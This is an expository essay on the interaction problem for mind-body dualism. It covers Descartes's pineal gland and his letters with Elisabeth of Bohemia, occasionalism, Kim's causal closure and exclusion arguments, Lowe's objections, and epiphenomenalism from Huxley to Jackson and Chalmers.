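# The Interaction Problem for Dualism: Can a Mind Outside the Physical World Receive from the Brain or Act on It?

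## What the interaction problem is and which way causes could run

Dualism is the view that minds and bodies differ so deeply that a complete physical description of a person would leave out the mind. Its main rival is physicalism, the view that everything, including the mind, is physical or determined by the physical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dualism* (2003, revised 2025) reports a 2020 survey in which 22 percent of professional philosophers accepted or leaned towards dualism about consciousness, compared with 51 percent for physicalism.

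Most present support for dualism comes from arguments about phenomenal consciousness, which is what it is like to have an experience, such as feeling pain or seeing red. In one well-known thought experiment, a scientist deaf from birth learns everything the physical sciences can teach about hearing, and then a surgeon enables him to hear. If he now learns something new, namely what sounds are like, then the physical facts he already knew were not all the facts. Physicalists reply that he gains only an ability, or a new way of grasping a fact he already knew.

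The interaction problem is the question of how a non-physical mind and a physical body could affect each other. Minds and bodies do seem to affect each other. For example, light on the retina produces an experience of red, and a decision to stand up is followed by standing up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* repeats the philosopher Keith Campbell's version of the problem, which consists of four claims that cannot all be true: the body is material, the mind is spiritual, the two interact, and spirit never interacts with matter. Physicalists reject the claim that the mind is spiritual. Dualists keep it, so they have to reject one of the last two.

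### Substances, properties and causes

Descartes used the word "substance" for something that can exist independently of any other thing. *The Mind-Body Problem* (Crane, 2025) gives a haircut as an example of something that is not a substance, because it cannot exist without your hair and is only a way your hair is. Descartes thought your mind, however, could exist without your body. Substance dualism is the view that a mind is a thing of its own kind, distinct from the body and able in principle to exist without it. A soul that outlived its body would be an example, although the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *René Descartes* points out that Descartes stopped short of proving that any soul does.

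Property dualism, a more modest view, holds that only physical things exist but that some of them also have non-physical mental properties. The brain of someone with a toothache has a weight, a temperature and a pattern of electrical activity. According to the property dualist, it also has the painfulness of the ache, which is none of those properties and does not follow from them. On this view, there is no separate mind that could exist without the brain.

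The interaction problem is different for substance dualists and property dualists. A substance dualist has to explain how a mind can move a body that is a separate thing. A property dualist holds that the brain, which plainly can move the body, has mental properties, and has to explain whether those properties contribute anything when it does. When a square paperweight dents soft clay, its shape and mass account for the dent and its colour does not. The property dualist has to say whether painfulness is like the shape or like the colour.

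A cause is an event that brings about another event or helps to. Most causes that people mention in conversation are partial. Striking a match, for example, lights it only if the match is dry and there is oxygen around. A sufficient cause needs no further help, so once it has happened the effect will follow. Where chance is involved, philosophers often count a cause as sufficient if it merely fixes the probability of the effect. In this sense, an unstable atom's even chance of decaying within the hour can have a sufficient cause, though nothing settles whether the atom will decay. A physical event is a change in the things and properties that the physical sciences describe, such as a neuron firing or a vocal cord tightening. Pains, decisions and thoughts are mental events, and physicalists and dualists disagree about whether they are also physical events.

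### Descartes's gland and Elisabeth's question

René Descartes (1596–1650) gave the problem its modern shape. Followers of Aristotle had treated the soul as the form of a living body, roughly what organises its matter into a living thing, which left a smaller gap between soul and body. Descartes described the material world as more like clockwork. He held that bodies are extended, meaning they take up space, and work by parts pushing on parts, while minds think and take up no space. Yet he also insisted in the *Meditations* (1641) that he was not lodged in his body like a sailor in a ship, because a person feels pain when their body is hurt, whereas a sailor learns of damage to the hull by looking at it.

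Descartes thought the soul and body acted on each other at the pineal gland, a tiny organ near the centre of the brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes and the Pineal Gland* sets out his reasons. Every other part of the brain seemed to him to come in pairs, but we see one thing with two eyes and have one thought at a time, so he reasoned that the doubled impressions had to merge in a single place. The gland was also small and easy to move. In his physiology, the nerves are hollow tubes containing fine threads and "animal spirits", a very thin, air-like matter. An injury tugs a thread, which opens a valve in the wall of a brain cavity. Spirits escape through the valve, and the change in flow leaves a pattern on the surface of the gland. The soul then has a sensation. In the other direction, the soul wills something, the gland tilts, and the tilt sends spirits down different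 nerves to the muscles.

Descartes got the pineal gland's anatomy wrong, including two points that the ancient physician Galen had already corrected. He thought that the gland hung in the middle of the brain's cavities and that arteries surrounded it. Correct anatomy would not have helped him, though, because the gland would still be matter. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* asks how anything could happen "in" the gland between it and a mind that is not in any place.

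On 6 May 1643, Elisabeth of Bohemia (1618–1680), a princess living in exile in The Hague, asked Descartes how a soul that only thinks can move the bodily spirits to produce a voluntary action. She thought a thing's motion depends on how much something pushes it, how it is pushed, and the shape and surface of whatever pushes it. Pushing requires contact and having a surface requires extension, but the soul as Descartes described it had no extension and could not touch anything. She therefore asked him for a fuller definition of the soul than that it thinks. Their letters are in Jonathan Bennett's modern English version, *Correspondence between Descartes and Princess Elisabeth* (2009).

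Descartes answered on 21 May that no question was fairer to ask him, and that he had written almost nothing on the point. He said we have a few basic notions, each of which can be understood only through itself. They include extension for the body, thought for the soul, and union for the two together. Our idea of the soul's power to move the body depends on the notion of union. He thought people go wrong when they explain one basic notion by another, for instance when they picture the soul pushing the body as one body pushes another. He used weight as an illustration. Many people had thought of a rock's weight as a real quality inside it that carries it downwards, and they had no trouble conceiving this, although nobody imagined weight pressing on the rock like a hand. Descartes thought this was bad physics, but he took the ease with which people believed it as a sign that we already have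 a notion of moving without contact, which we were given for thinking about the soul.

Elisabeth was not persuaded. On 10 June she asked why an idea that Descartes himself considered false of rocks should convince her of anything about souls. She wrote that she would find it easier to grant matter and extension to the soul than to accept that an immaterial thing could move a body and be moved by one. Descartes replied on 28 June that everyone knows the union of soul and body from the senses and ordinary life, and that abstract meditation only obscures it. He added that the human mind cannot clearly conceive at the same time that soul and body are distinct and that they are united, because that would mean conceiving them as both two things and one. On 1 July she wrote back that the senses showed her that the soul moves the body, but not how. She suggested that the soul might have unknown properties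 and be extended after all. No answer to this letter has survived. When other critics raised the same question, Descartes wrote in January 1646 that it presupposed an explanation of the union, which he had "not yet dealt with at all".

Part of Descartes's reply to Elisabeth is easier to defend now, because physics has dropped her assumption that bodies move only when something touches them. If causation is only one sort of event regularly following another, as philosophers in the tradition of David Hume hold, then a thought can cause a movement as easily as anything else can. A dualist may also say that every theory has to stop explaining somewhere, as physics does with its basic forces.

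Descartes treats the union of mind and body as basic, but this explains little. Physicists who treat a force as basic can still say how strong it is, what it acts on and how it varies with distance. Descartes's notion of union does not even explain why a decision to speak moves the tongue rather than the foot. Elisabeth accepted that soul and body were united and wanted to know how, so an appeal to the experience of union only told her what she already accepted. Critics today worry less about how a mind could push a body than about whether there is anything left for it to cause, given causal closure, the principle that every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. An older objection, which goes back to Leibniz, is that a mind acting on matter would break a conservation law.

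### The two arrows

Suppose you stub your toe and say "that hurts". The impact sends signals up the nerves of your leg and spine, your brain goes into a certain state, and you feel pain. Then another brain state sends signals to your chest, throat and tongue, and you say the words. For a physicalist, the pain is itself one of these brain events or is fixed by them, so the whole sequence stays within the physical world. For a dualist, the pain is outside the physical world, so the sequence needs causation in two directions: from brain to mind, where the brain state produces the pain, and from mind to brain, where the pain helps to produce the words.

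A dualist need not accept that causes run in both directions, from brain to mind and from mind to brain. Both substance dualists and property dualists can hold any of the possible combinations below.

| Which way causes run | Name | The stubbed toe | What the view then has to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both ways | Interactionism | The brain state causes the pain, and the pain helps cause the words | How a mind can make a difference in a world that physics seems to cover |
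| Brain to mind only | Receiving-only model (the standard version is epiphenomenalism) | The brain causes the pain and also, by a separate route, the words | How "that hurts" can report a pain that had no part in producing it |
| Mind to brain only | Projection-only model | The mind helps cause the words, but the injury does not cause the pain | Why the pain comes just when the toe hits the table |
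| Neither | Parallelism and occasionalism | Pain and words arrive in step, and neither body nor mind acts on the other | What keeps them in step |

The overviews in the two encyclopedias list interactionism, epiphenomenalism and parallelism but not the projection-only model, which is also a possible combination.

The receiving-only model, in which the brain affects the mind but the mind does not affect the brain, still has to answer Elisabeth's question. If it is mysterious how something non-physical could affect a brain, it should be just as mysterious how a brain could produce something non-physical, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point against epiphenomenalism. The model's advantage is that physical processes can run undisturbed, because the mind has no effect on them.

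If the brain acts on the mind, its influence has to explain more than sensation. In her letter of 10 June Elisabeth also asked how a soul that has learned to reason well, and that has nothing in common with the body, can lose the ability because of "vapours", a bodily disorder that people of her time blamed for disturbances of mind. Stencil (2023), in *Elisabeth of Bohemia on the Soul*, treats this as a separate objection from the one about pushing, and compares it with rapid blood loss. Someone who is bleeding heavily has new sensations, but their thinking also slows down and becomes disordered. So a dualist who accepts that the brain acts on the mind must allow that it can impair thinking as well as supply information, and a dualist who denies this influence has to explain such cases without it.

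Two philosophers in the generations after Descartes denied that mind and body act on each other at all. Malebranche, in *The Search for Truth*, argued that there is no necessary connection between willing to move an arm and the arm's moving, and that God's will moves it on the occasion of ours. This view, occasionalism, also applies to injuries. Chamberlain (2021), in *The Most Dangerous Error*, cites Malebranche's remark that when he stubs his toe his senses make it seem that objects act on him, which he considered an illusion. Malebranche did not devise the doctrine to repair Descartes's theory. Schmaltz (2015), in *Occasionalism*, traces it to much older theological concerns, and Malebranche also denied that colliding billiard balls have real causal power. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz thought that occasionalism explained ordinary events by miracle. His alternative, published in 1695 and translated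 as *A New System of the nature and communication of substances* (2004), was pre-established harmony: God made each soul and each body at the start so that each follows only its own laws and yet always agrees with the other. Leibniz, in *The Nature and Communication of Substances*, compares them to two clocks that keep the same time. The clocks could agree because one influences the other, because a craftsman keeps correcting them, or because their maker built them so well that they never drift apart, and Leibniz chose the last explanation. Both systems avoid Elisabeth's question by relying on God to coordinate mind and body, and without God the match between injuries and pains would be an endless run of coincidences. Even with God, no injury causes pain in the ordinary sense, and on Leibniz's version a soul would have the same experiences if nothing existed besides itself and God. Few philosophers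 now accept these consequences, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dualism and Mind* describes both theories as "largely relics of history".

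## The causal closure argument against a mind outside physics

Physicalists object that even if Elisabeth's question had an answer and a soul could move a body, physical processes in the body already cause all of its movements.

When a person stubs a toe and says "that hurts", the tongue moves because its muscles contract. The muscles contract because nerve cells release a chemical onto them, and those cells fire because other cells in the brain have fired. If each event in this chain has a physical cause that is enough to produce it, a non-physical pain makes no difference to whether the person says the words.

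Put more carefully, the argument uses four claims, each of which looks plausible by itself:

- Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause (causal closure).
- Some mental events have physical effects.
- The physical effects of mental events are not systematically overdetermined. In other words, they do not regularly have two separate causes, each sufficient by itself.
- Mental events are not physical events.

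The four claims cannot all be true. Suppose the pain helps to cause the words. By closure, the words also have a sufficient physical cause, a pattern of firing in the brain. If the pain is not physical, it is neither that pattern nor any part of it, so the words have two separate causes, and the pain is surplus because the pattern was already enough. The same holds whenever a mental event has a physical effect, so these effects are systematically overdetermined. Physicalists conclude that the pain was a physical event, and anyone who disagrees has to give up one of the other claims.

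| Position | Claim its holders reject | Their account of "that hurts" |
|---|---|---|
| Physicalism | Mental events are not physical | The pain is a brain event, or nothing over and above one |
| Interactionism and the projection-only model | Causal closure | The brain state was not enough to produce the words without the mind |
| Epiphenomenalism and parallelism | Mental events have physical effects | The brain produced the words and the pain did not |
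| Overdetermination dualism | No systematic overdetermination | The brain state and the pain were each enough |

Malebranche's occasionalism gives up both closure and the claim that mental events have physical effects, because it leaves God as the only real cause.

### Kim's exclusion argument

Jaegwon Kim, who did more than anyone to develop this reasoning, points out in *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough* (2005) that closure by itself does not refute dualism. Immaterial souls could exist outside space and time as long as they did not interfere with physical events. Closure is therefore compatible with Leibniz's pre-established harmony but not with Descartes's interactionism. Closure also does not say that a physical event has only physical causes. To get that result, Kim adds a principle of causal exclusion: if an event has a sufficient cause at a certain time, no other event at that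 time can be a cause of it, except in genuine cases of overdetermination.

The exclusion principle does not favour physical causes over mental ones, so Kim needs a further argument for dropping the mental cause. Suppose a pain causes a wish for an aspirin. Kim assumes that bodily processes wholly determine what happens in our mental lives, a relation called supervenience. The wish therefore occurs because a certain brain state, W, occurs. Given W, the wish would have occurred whatever came before, so the pain can bring about the wish only by bringing about W. (In the same way, you can change how beautiful a painting is only by changing the paint.) But the pain also depends on a brain state, N, which is sufficient for W. So W has two candidate causes, N and the pain, and the exclusion principle requires us to drop one. If we drop N, closure requires another physical cause for W, and we face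 the same choice again. If we drop the pain, N causes W and no further choice arises. The wish then follows the pain without being caused by it, as one shadow of a moving car follows another.

Kim, the argument's best-known defender, aimed it at fellow physicalists who hold that mental properties depend on physical ones without being identical to them. It applies equally to property dualists who think that brain states give rise to experiences by law. Kim thought that beliefs and desires escape the argument, because we can define them by their causes and effects and then identify them with the brain states that have those causes and effects. He did not think we could do this for felt qualities, such as how pain feels. As Ney (2022) notes in *Overdetermination and Causal Closure*, he accepted that these qualities are real, irreducible and without physical effects, which made him an epiphenomenalist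 about phenomenal consciousness.

### The firing squad

A dualist could accept overdetermination. If two soldiers' bullets hit a prisoner at the same moment and either would have killed him, his death has two sufficient causes. This is coherent, so the dualist can ask why a brain event and a mental event could not both be sufficient causes of the same action.

Kroedel gives two conditions for such a case in *The Exclusion Problem*: the victim would still have died if only the first soldier had fired, and also if only the second had. For the stubbed toe, the conditions are that the words would still have come if the brain state had occurred without the pain, and also if the pain had occurred without the brain state. The second condition is hard to believe, because the pain would have to move the tongue while the relevant nerve cells were inactive. Montero remarks in *Varieties of Causal Closure*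 that no bodily movement is known to occur without bodily antecedents.

On the overdetermination view, every deliberate word or gesture has two sufficient causes, one mental and one physical, that arrive at the same time. Two bullets from a firing squad can also arrive together, but firing squads are rare, and an officer's order coordinates the shots. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Stephen Schiffer's comment that "it is hard to believe that God is such a bad engineer". Even E. J. Lowe, who defended interactionism, thought that most interactionists would want to avoid this view, and in *Causal Closure Principles and Emergentism* (2000) he says that it looks suspiciously ad hoc. Eugene Mills, by contrast, has defended it as the dualist's most plausible option. A dualist can remove the coincidence by saying that the brain state produces the pain by a law of nature, so that the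 two always occur together. But the pain would still be unnecessary, since the person would have said the same words without it.

Bennett (2007), in *Exclusion Again*, argues that physicalists who think pains are distinct from brain states do not face the same difficulty as dualists. When a wall falls on a car, the wall and its bricks both crush the roof, but nobody would say the roof had been crushed twice. An effect can have two sufficient causes without being overdetermined if the causes are closely enough related. For a physicalist, pain and brain state are related in this way, because the physical facts and laws rule out having one without the other. For a dualist, a separate law connects them, and it could have failed to hold. Bennett concludes that dualists must choose between a mind without effects, overdetermination of every action, and gaps in physical causation. She does not count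 this as a refutation, because a dualist can accept the gaps without contradiction. Whether that is plausible remains unsettled.

Kroedel thinks dualists can avoid the choice if they hold that the laws connecting minds to brains are harder to break than ordinary physical laws. On that view, if someone had had a headache without the usual brain state, another brain state would have produced it, perhaps in a different type of nerve fibre implanted in the head. Those fibres might not have been connected to the arm in the right way, so the person might not have reached for the aspirin. One of the firing-squad conditions would then be false, and the headache and the brain state could both be causes without overdetermination. This works if causation is a matter of what would have happened otherwise. Kim means a stronger relation, in which a cause produces its effect, and it is much less clear that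 Kroedel's headache produces anything.

### Versions of closure

Kroedel also describes a jury of two whose verdict must be unanimous. Both jurors vote to convict, and the defendant goes to prison. Each vote is a cause of the imprisonment, but neither is enough alone, so there is no overdetermination. An interactionist would like to say that mind and brain work together in the same way. The closure principle rules this out because it requires a sufficient physical cause, which means the brain's contribution would be enough without the mind's.

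Small differences of wording like this one decide whether the argument works, and physicalists have not agreed on a wording. Gibb, in *The Causal Closure Principle*, lists nine published versions, which are not equivalent. Most of them belong to one of these kinds:

- Weak closure: a physical event with a cause always has a sufficient physical one, but it may have others too.
- Strong closure: physical events have no non-physical causes.
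- Probabilistic closure: earlier physical events fix the chance of every physical event.

Some writers call the weak version "completeness" and use "closure" only for the strong one, so two philosophers who disagree about "closure" may just mean different things by the word.

With strong closure, the argument needs no premise about overdetermination. If nothing non-physical causes a physical event and pains do cause physical events, those pains are physical. With weak closure, the argument is valid only if we add the ban on overdetermination and the physical cause is sufficient. Kim officially claims only that if a physical event has a cause at a given time, it has a physical cause at that time. Taken literally, this would allow the case of the two jurors, although he goes on to argue as if the physical cause were sufficient.

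Montero examines a weak version of causal closure that covers only physical events with a sufficient cause of some kind, since some physical events, such as the Big Bang, may have none. The argument then shows only that the mental causes of events with sufficient causes are physical. It does not rule out a nonphysical mind that contributes to events with only partial causes. Montero considers this gap fairly harmless, because it would be odd if only some mental causes were physical.

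The probabilistic version allows for indeterministic physics. If the state of the brain fixes the chance of the words at 90 percent, a mind that raised it to 95 percent would violate the principle. A mind that left the chance unchanged would resemble a surplus bullet, and the ban on overdetermination is supposed to exclude it. Bennett thinks that replacing the weak version with this one changes little, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* agrees. A dualist may still suggest that the mind settles which possible outcome occurs without altering the chances.

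Montero also describes a two-way principle, which rules out causation between the physical and the non-physical in either direction and so would exclude the receiving-only model as well. Physicalists do not need it to refute interactionism, and it is much harder to support, because a physical cause could have a non-physical effect without any change to the physical world.

### Lowe's dilemma

Lowe argued that every version of causal closure is either too weak to contradict interactionism or so strong that only someone who already accepts physicalism would believe it.

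Lowe thinks strong closure is too strong. Interactionists believe that non-physical events have physical effects, and strong closure denies this, so they can say it begs the question. Physicalists can answer that a premise does not beg the question if there is independent evidence for it, and they think physics and physiology supply some. The dispute is then about whether that evidence shows not only that physical events have sufficient physical causes, but also that they have no other causes.

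In defending the argument, Ney argues that the ban on overdetermination follows from closure and is not a separate premise. If Billy and Suzy throw rocks that hit a window at the same moment, a complete account of why it broke has to mention both. So if a non-physical event overdetermined even one physical event, the complete explanation of that event would include something non-physical, and closure would be false. This leaves the argument with one fewer premise, but it depends on reading closure as a claim about complete explanation, which someone who grants only that the brain state was sufficient has not accepted. Ney says that critics would do best to attack this link between closure and the ban on overdetermination. *Nonreductive Physicalism and the Problem of Strong Closure* warns that some recent arguments for closure, if they succeed, establish a far stronger principle that also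 causes problems for physicalists who think that mental properties are distinct from physical ones.

Lowe says weak closure is too weak because it allows the mind to be a link between a physical cause and its physical effect. If the brain state causes the pain and the pain causes the words, the words have a sufficient physical cause in the brain state. They are not overdetermined, because the brain state and the pain are stages in one causal chain. An interactionist can therefore accept weak closure and still hold that the pain is non-physical and that the words would not have occurred without it.

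The obvious repair is to require a sufficient physical cause at every time at which the event has any cause. There would then have to be a physical state sufficient for the words even while the pain is occurring. The first of Lowe's two objections is that a brain event might cause the pain at the same instant, and the physical events at that instant might be sufficient for the words only because one of them causes the words by way of the pain. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke had argued that a case like this would still be overdetermination. He compared it to a bonfire that you light by pressing an electric switch, while I take your pressing it as my signal to put a match to the wood. Lowe replied that the bonfire would have lit without my match, whereas in his case the words would not have come without the pain.

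The other objection is that the repaired principle goes beyond the evidence. Suppose researchers find a sufficient physical cause of an arm movement in the brain 100 milliseconds before it happens, and a dualist proposes that this cause works through a mental event 90 milliseconds before the movement. The principle implies that there is also a sufficient physical cause at 90 milliseconds, and at every other moment up to the movement, even though no one has looked for these causes.

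Physicalists have tried to exclude the non-physical middle link by definition. In a footnote, Montero takes "sufficient physical cause" to mean one with no non-physical link in the chain. Hyde (2023), in *The Argument from the Functionality of Explanation and the Causal Closure Argument*, a paper in an undergraduate journal, says that closure was always meant to be about direct causes, and restates it as the principle that all physical events have only direct physical causes. Both definitions make the argument valid, but Hyde's is very close to strong closure, and Montero's requires evidence about every link in the chain.

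A better reply to Lowe is that physical laws apply to the state of a system at any moment. Bishop, in *The Hidden Premise in the Causal Argument for Physicalism*, describes closure as roughly the claim that fundamental laws and prior physical events fully determine all physical effects. In Lowe's example, the physical state 90 milliseconds before the movement is not enough to produce it, so a physicist who applied the laws to that state would get the wrong answer or none. Lowe's scenario therefore satisfies weak closure but contradicts physics as physicists normally use it. It is also reasonable to believe in causes at moments nobody has checked, just as astronomers assume that the laws hold for a planet between sightings. How far this reply helps the physicalist depends on how well the laws have been tested inside brains.

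Lowe also thought that a middle link might explain something. If a slate blown off a roof by the wind kills a passing man, his death is a coincidence, but it is not one if a jealous neighbour rigged a tripwire to bring the slate down. When scientists trace an arm movement back into the brain, they find many nerve events that seem independent of one another, and Lowe suggested that a mental event might bring them together. Vicens (2014), in *Physical Causal Closure and Non-Coincidental Mental Causation*, objects that Lowe's reasoning requires causation both to be transitive (if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C) and not to be. If Vicens is right, Lowe may show that dualism is consistent with closure, but not that the mind explains anything.

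Lowe's last proposal allows every link in the chain of immediate causes to be physical. The mind instead causes the fact that certain brain events cause a certain movement. He illustrates this with God choosing to create a world that has no first moment. Every event in that world has an earlier physical cause, but God's choice still explains why a world with those causes exists. Lowe does not say how a human decision could do something similar, and thinks it may be unreasonable to ask for a mechanism. The proposal is coherent, but it gives no reason to think that minds work this way.

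Gibb attacks an assumption that nearly all the versions share, that a physical event with a cause has a sufficient cause or at least one that fixes its chances. In one example, someone presses a button that blows up a barrier protecting a vase from a thrown rock, and the rock breaks the vase. On the theory that causation consists in things exercising their powers, the causes of the breakage include the rock's momentum and the vase's fragility but not the press of the button, which only removed something that would have prevented the breakage. These causes would not have been enough if the barrier had stayed in place, so the breakage had no sufficient cause. A dualist could say that the mind acts on the brain in the same way, by removing something that would have prevented a physical event, and Gibb holds that an interactionist model can satisfy even strong closure. A physicalist can reply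 that this only changes what we call a cause, because if the brain would have done something else without the mind, then the physical facts did not settle what it did.

### A world with one switch

Montero compares the interactionist's mind to a ghost that flips switches in a machine. Physicalists say that other parts of the machine already flip every switch. A small imaginary world can show how different kinds of ghost would affect the physical record.

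The world lasts for 100 steps. Each step has a stimulus, S, which is 0 or 1, and a switch, B, which moves to 0 or 1. The physical law is that B copies S. A physicist in this world can record S and B but cannot observe M, a mind outside the physical world.

Suppose first that M only copies B, as on the receiving-only model. The law holds 100 times out of 100, and the record stays the same if we delete M. The record would also stay the same if M pushed the switch towards the position S was already sending it to, as in the firing squad case. The physicist could not tell either world from one with no mind in it.

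On the projection-only model, M runs on its own and acts on the switch. Say it flips B on 10 of the steps. The law then fails 10 times, and closure fails too, because S was not enough to fix B. M makes a difference, but it cannot respond to anything physical, because nothing physical affects it. If S showed whether a stove was hot, M's actions would match the stove's temperature only by luck. If the exceptions showed no pattern, the physicist might decide that B copies S nine times out of ten and put the rest down to chance.

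Now let causes run both ways. M stores the previous position of B, and flips the switch whenever the stored value is 1. At the first step it has stored 0. The first eight steps might go like this:

| Step | S | Value stored in M | B | Does B copy S? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | No |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | No |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | No |
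| 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

The old law fails five times here, and it would fail on about half of the 100 steps if S varied like coin tosses. But another law fits every step. B is 1 when exactly one of S and the previous B is 1, and 0 otherwise, which engineers write as "B = S XOR previous B". The physicist would conclude that the switch has a physical memory, because an ordinary electronic latch, which holds a value until the next step, would produce the same record.

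M is now a middle link of the kind Lowe described. S and B's previous position are both physical and together sufficient for B's new position, so weak closure holds at every step. There is no overdetermination, yet M matters, because without it B would go back to copying S. Suppose also that the switch springs back to a neutral position between steps, so that only M holds the previous value during those intervals. If M is non-physical, the physical state at that moment is not sufficient for what happens next, and closure at every moment is false. That principle is true if M is physical, but the record of S and B is the same in both cases.

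### What "physical" means

The physicist might say that M, in the world with one switch, is physical because the laws of physics now cover it. But then M was non-physical until the physicist revised the law, although nothing about M changed. The answer also faces a problem named after the philosopher Carl Hempel. If "physical" means whatever present-day physics describes, then a particle that physicists discover next week will not be physical, and closure is probably false, since present-day physics is probably incomplete. If it means whatever a finished physics will describe, nobody knows yet what closure rules out, and finished physics might even include minds.

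Montero thinks that defining the physical by reference to physics would leave physicalists and dualists with nothing to disagree about. She mentions the physicist Eugene Wigner's hypothesis that quantum physics needs acts of consciousness to explain how a range of possible measurement results becomes a single one. If a final theory included such acts as basic, physics would cover consciousness, and a dualist could readily accept the theory. This also affects Kim's argument that if closure were false, a complete physics would be impossible even as an ideal. On Montero's view, physics could be complete and still include basic mental properties, so its success would not show that the mental depends on anything else.

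She proposes that, in debates about the mind, "physical" should mean "fundamentally nonmental", or not mental at the most basic level. Closure then becomes the claim that everything nonmental that has a sufficient cause has a sufficient nonmental one, and the conclusion is that the mind is nonmental at bottom. Dualists cannot accept this conclusion, so there is a real disagreement again. In the world with one switch, the disagreement is about what M is made of. The physicalist is right if M is a latch, or a mind made entirely of nonmental parts. The dualist is right if the stored value is an experience that is not made of anything nonmental, even though M obeys an exact law that the physicist has written down. More records of S and B would not help, because both sides predict the same ones, so the physicist would have to open the switch and look for a latch.

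## Minds that only receive from the brain

A dualist who accepts causal closure can still hold that pains are non-physical by denying that they have physical effects, as epiphenomenalists do. Most epiphenomenalists arrive at this view because they think there are good arguments against identifying experiences with anything physical, and good evidence that physical causes are enough to move the body.

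### Huxley's steam whistle

The biologist Thomas Henry Huxley gave the best-known early statement of the view in *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History* (1874). Descartes had thought that animals were machines without consciousness. Huxley agreed that they were machines but thought they had feelings, because they have the part of the brain that seems to serve consciousness in people. He wrote that anyone who sticks a pin in himself can confirm that an event in the nervous system comes immediately before a sensation, and he saw as much reason to call that event the cause of the sensation as to call any event the cause of another. He saw no evidence that sensations or volitions act on the brain. Frogs that he took to be unconscious hopped and swam as well as conscious ones. He concluded that an animal's consciousness has no more influence on its body than a steam whistle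 has on the machinery of a locomotive.

Huxley also described a patient, F., who had spells in which he seemed unaware of most of his surroundings. During one of them, F. was writing a letter on the top sheet of a pile when someone pulled the sheet away. He carried on writing on the next sheet, and the same thing happened until the fifth sheet held only his signature. He then read over the otherwise blank page, moving his lips, and wrote corrections where the words on the missing sheets had needed them. Huxley admitted that nobody could prove F. was unconscious. Even if F. was unconscious, he did not behave normally, since he saw a match in his own hand but not one that someone else held in front of his eyes. An interactionist could say that F. needed consciousness to notice the other match. Huxley could answer that F.'s brain was also in an unusual state, and the case does not settle who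 is right.

He thought the same reasoning applied to people. On his view, the feeling of willing an action is a sign of the brain state that causes the action, and does not cause anything. He did not think this abolished free will. A greyhound chasing a hare is free because nothing prevents it from doing what it wants, although its brain produces both the desire and the running.

If volitions never move matter, nobody has to explain how they could. But Elisabeth's question still applies to how a brain could affect something non-physical. Huxley replied that we understand this as much or as little as we understand any causation, and he compared the way the brain produces sensation to the way an iron rod grows hot when hammered. The comparison makes his view look stronger than it is, because physicists can explain the heat as motion among the iron's particles, and nobody has a similar explanation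 of pain. An epiphenomenalist has to treat the link between brain states and pains as a basic law.

### The modern case

The thought experiment about a scientist who knows all the physical facts about a sense he has never used is a version of one in Jackson's *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982). Jackson's scientist, Mary, has spent her life in a black-and-white room, and he argues that she learns something when she first sees colour. Jackson thought people resisted non-physical qualia (the felt qualities of experience, such as the hurtfulness of a pain) mainly because they believed qualia would have to act on the brain, which is hard to maintain "without sounding like someone who believes in fairies". He therefore set out to show that qualia need not act on the brain.

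Jackson claimed less than Huxley. He defended only the possibility that qualia make no difference to the physical world, and he took no position on whether beliefs and decisions do. He also allowed that qualia might affect other mental states, and thought this might be necessary to explain how we become aware of them. The philosopher William Robinson, who both surveys and defends epiphenomenalism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism* (1999), points out that if a pain caused the belief that one is in pain, and that belief caused speech, the pain would have a physical effect. So if pains have no physical effects, either they do not cause such beliefs or the beliefs have no physical effects either.

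David Chalmers took a similar route in *The Conscious Mind* (1996), where he made it a rule not to dispute established science. He argued from four premises: conscious experience exists; the physical facts do not logically guarantee the facts about experience; if they do not, materialism is false; and the physical world is causally closed. He concluded that experience is not physical but arises from the brain by laws of nature. He rejected interactionism partly because it needs gaps in physics for the mind to fill, and he thought the evidence suggested that there are none.

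Chalmers thought his property dualism might lead to epiphenomenalism but did not have to. Bertrand Russell had suggested that physics describes only how things affect one another, not what they are like in themselves. If experience is part of what they are like in themselves, it belongs to the things that do the causing. Chalmers wrote that the causal relevance of experience "remains open". *Against Chalmers' Epiphenomenalism* quotes this remark but argues that the spirit of his argument is still epiphenomenalist. In *Consciousness and its Place in Nature* (2003), Chalmers called epiphenomenalism coherent but inelegant, because it ties experience so loosely to the rest of nature. He also admitted that his earlier physics-based objection to interactionism had been "much too glib". Without that objection, a dualist has little reason to deny that pains have effects.

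Robinson adds an argument that goes back to the psychologist Wilhelm Wundt. Even a simple sensation, such as a patch of red, depends on complicated nerve processes, and so does any action that follows it. For the sensation to contribute to the action, something simple would have to produce something complicated, even though the complicated processes behind the sensation are already available to produce the action. The argument is suggestive but not strong, because a simple event can set off a complicated one if the conditions are right, as a starting pistol sets off a race when the runners are ready.

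Jackson later rejected the knowledge argument, which had been his reason for believing in epiphenomenal qualia. In *Postscript on Qualia*, he says that in our world someone could in principle deduce the redness of red from enough physical information. His change of mind did not affect his replies to people who say that such qualia are impossible.

### The objection that it is absurd

Many people reject epiphenomenalism because it seems obvious that pain makes us cry out and pull away. Robinson thinks this argument may have persuaded more people than any other.

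The epiphenomenalist answers that one event can regularly follow another without being its effect, if both have a common cause. A falling barometer comes before a storm, but low pressure causes both. In Jackson's example, a Western shows the image of Lee Marvin's fist moving across the screen and then the image of John Wayne's head jerking back. The first image seems to cause the second, but the film and the projector produce both. In the same way, a brain event could cause the pain and also start the nerve activity that ends in the person saying "that hurts". It may even be true that the person would not have spoken without the pain, but this doesn't show that the pain caused the speech, just as a barometer doesn't cause a storm even if there might have been no storm had it not fallen.

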